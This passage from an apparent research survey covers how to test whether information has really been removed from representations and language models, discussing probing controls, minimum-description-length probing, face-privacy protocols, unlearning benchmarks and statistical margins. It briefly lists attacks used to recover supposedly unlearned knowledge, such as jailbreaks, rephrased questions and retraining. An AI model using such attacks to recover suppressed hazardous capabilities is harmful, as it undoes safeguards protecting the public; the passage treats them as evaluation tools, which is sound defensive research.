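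Random labels are still useful for showing how high an attacker can score by luck. Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the gender labels among people 1,000 times and rescored the attackers' predictions each time. In 97.5% of the shuffles, the best attacker scored at or below a limit that ranged from 50.0% to 51.4%, depending on the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) retrained its probes on shuffled labels instead. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, these control probes scored within 0.2 points of chance, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

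Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.5% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would have been the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A random label can be easy to learn because the representation identifies the word clearly, so a high score on the control task does not always come from the probe's own capacity.

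Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In their "online" version, sender and receiver proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
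3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and both sides repeat the last two steps until all the labels have arrived.

With K possible labels and n₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

n₁ log₂ K + the sum of each probe's log loss, in bits, on the block after its training data.

A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code for the labels. In ELMo's lowest layer, probes predicted the random labels with 96.3% accuracy and the real ones with 93.7%, but the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173. In the next layer, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96.

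Code length is useful for testing removal because it reflects how much labelled data an attacker needs to recover the information. A probe might need a hundred examples to predict gender from one erased embedding and a million from another, even if its final accuracy is the same on both. Relearning tests measure something similar when they count the training steps or tokens needed to restore an ability. However, a long code cannot prove removal, because a better probe might shorten it.

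### Existing protocols for faces and unlearning

*Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard procedure for face recognition. In the strict version, developers divide the people in a dataset into groups, train the removal method on some groups and tune it on others. They apply the finished method to the remaining people, then split those people again to train, tune and test the attackers. A looser version reuses people from the earlier stages when data are scarce, which risks making the method look better than it is.

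Under the recommended procedure, developers train random forests, SVMs, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, each on both protected and unprotected templates. They report the balanced accuracy of the most successful classifier, and recognition errors at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. This procedure would have exposed much of PFRNet's leakage, because an ordinary SVM could detect it. It might have missed most of PE-MIU's leakage, because none of the four classifiers realigns shuffled blocks as PE-MIU's own comparison function does.

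The protocol's combined score is also easy to misread. If AE and AE′ are the attacker's error rates before and after protection, and RE and RE′ are the recognition error rates, the score is

(AE′ − AE)/AE − (RE′ − RE)/RE.

Suppose a method raises the attacker's error from 2% to 10% and the recognition error from 1% to 1.5%. The attacker is still right 90% of the time, but the score is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which looks excellent.

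Tests of unlearning are less settled. TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, compares an unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never trained on those facts. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that WMDP has no such comparison and measures only whether a capability has been suppressed. *K-Bench* (2026) objects that both benchmarks, and a third called MUSE, test the model through a single channel, so a model that refuses to answer can pass even if the information is recoverable another way. A toolkit called OpenUnlearning combines the three benchmarks with 13 unlearning methods and 16 measures, but it has the same weakness. *PrivUn* (2026) adds that none of the three benchmarks includes an attacker who retrains the model.

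Other recent work fills some of these gaps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) asks each question in several forms, with and without harmless examples in the prompt, and counts a fact as known if any answer is correct. This reveals much more remaining knowledge than the usual scoring. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) combines jailbreaks with two kinds of retraining, and finds that training on the forgotten subject undoes more of the unlearning than training on unrelated text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats adding related material to the prompt, such as a book summary, as another form of relearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that the model knew the target facts before unlearning, since otherwise there is nothing to remove.

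### A protocol for both settings

Together, the cases suggest a protocol for both embeddings and language models. Each part of it guards against an error that someone has made or nearly made.

1. **Use fresh attackers of several families.** The training adversary's score is no guide, and no single family of attackers is always strongest. Among 196 settings of earlier methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested, a deep network was the best attacker on 127 and an SVM on 46. At least one attacker should exploit the design of the method, as matching did with PE-MIU. For language models, the attacks should include rephrased questions, jailbreaks and retraining.

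2. **Test on unseen people or independent facts.** Otherwise an attacker may recognise individuals, or retraining may simply teach the model the answers. For language models, Deeb and Roger's method of training on some forgotten facts and testing on others guards against this.

3. **Hold the permitted task constant.** Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis exposed leakage in the X-ray embeddings that two common audits had missed. He and colleagues recommend reporting each diagnosis group separately as well, because an average can hide a group in which the attack works. In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to drop questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

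4. **Include a control that ignores the unwanted label.** Any method that degrades or compresses a representation may reduce leakage by accident. Öztürk and colleagues therefore dropped dimensions without using gender labels. For four of the ten earlier methods, this control recognised people at least as well with no more leakage at nearly every setting between 54.6% and 91.0% gender accuracy, so the gender labels had gained those methods almost nothing. Keeping only the main components was still not enough to hide gender completely. When gender prediction was near chance, the true match rate was at most 5.1%. A comparable control for unlearning would disturb the weights by the same amount without using the hazardous text.

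5. **Check utility under realistic conditions.** This catches methods that hide an attribute by making everyone's template nearly identical. A lenient false match rate can conceal such damage, so the test should use a rate that a real system would accept. Language models need questions close to the removed subject, where MMLU can miss a loss.

6. **Compare with a model that never had the knowledge.** Without one, testers cannot tell whether fast relearning comes from old knowledge or from an easy subject. The English-only model served this purpose in the test that exposed hidden knowledge of Korean. Relearning more slowly than such a model is not proof of a deeper removal, though, as the models trained with gradient ascent showed.

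7. **State the attacker's budget.** A result means little without the attacker's data, computing power and access. Öztürk and colleagues trained their deep attacker on about 3.1 million labelled images, but fitted the SVM to only 86,000. Attacks on filtered language models have ranged from about 500,000 tokens of fine-tuning to 305 million, so surviving one is hardly comparable to surviving the other.

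Running all of this is expensive, particularly training another language model. Developers of large models may have to run the comparison on a smaller model and argue that the result carries over, which is a weaker claim.

### How small a leak a test can detect

Even with a good protocol, a score near chance has a margin of error. Suppose an attacker makes one prediction for each of 3,531 people, the number in the IJB-C face benchmark, and is right half the time. If the predictions are independent, the standard error is

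√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,531) = 0.0084.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 1.6 percentage points. The test therefore cannot rule out a leak of that size with the attacker used, let alone a better one. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 38,400 people.

Unequal groups widen the margin slightly. With IJB-C's 2,203 men and 1,328 women, it is about 1.7 points for balanced accuracy. Extra photographs help less than extra people, because an attacker who misjudges one photograph of a person is likely to misjudge others. Öztürk and colleagues tested 33,584 face images of 3,527 people, and treating every image as independent would give a margin of 0.5 points, which is too narrow. Reporting only the best of several attackers also biases the score upward. Templates that kept almost no information about the original face still gave a best score of 50.5%.

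Tests of dangerous knowledge are usually much smaller. In the relearning test by Xiao and colleagues, one split holds out about 41 of the security questions. If that were the whole test, the 95% interval around their best MCU result, 31.6%, would run from about 17% to 46%. That range is compatible with guessing, but also with the model keeping a substantial part of the knowledge behind its original score of 57.6%. A margin of 5 points around the guessing rate would require about 290 held-out facts, more than the full question set for either subject in that study.
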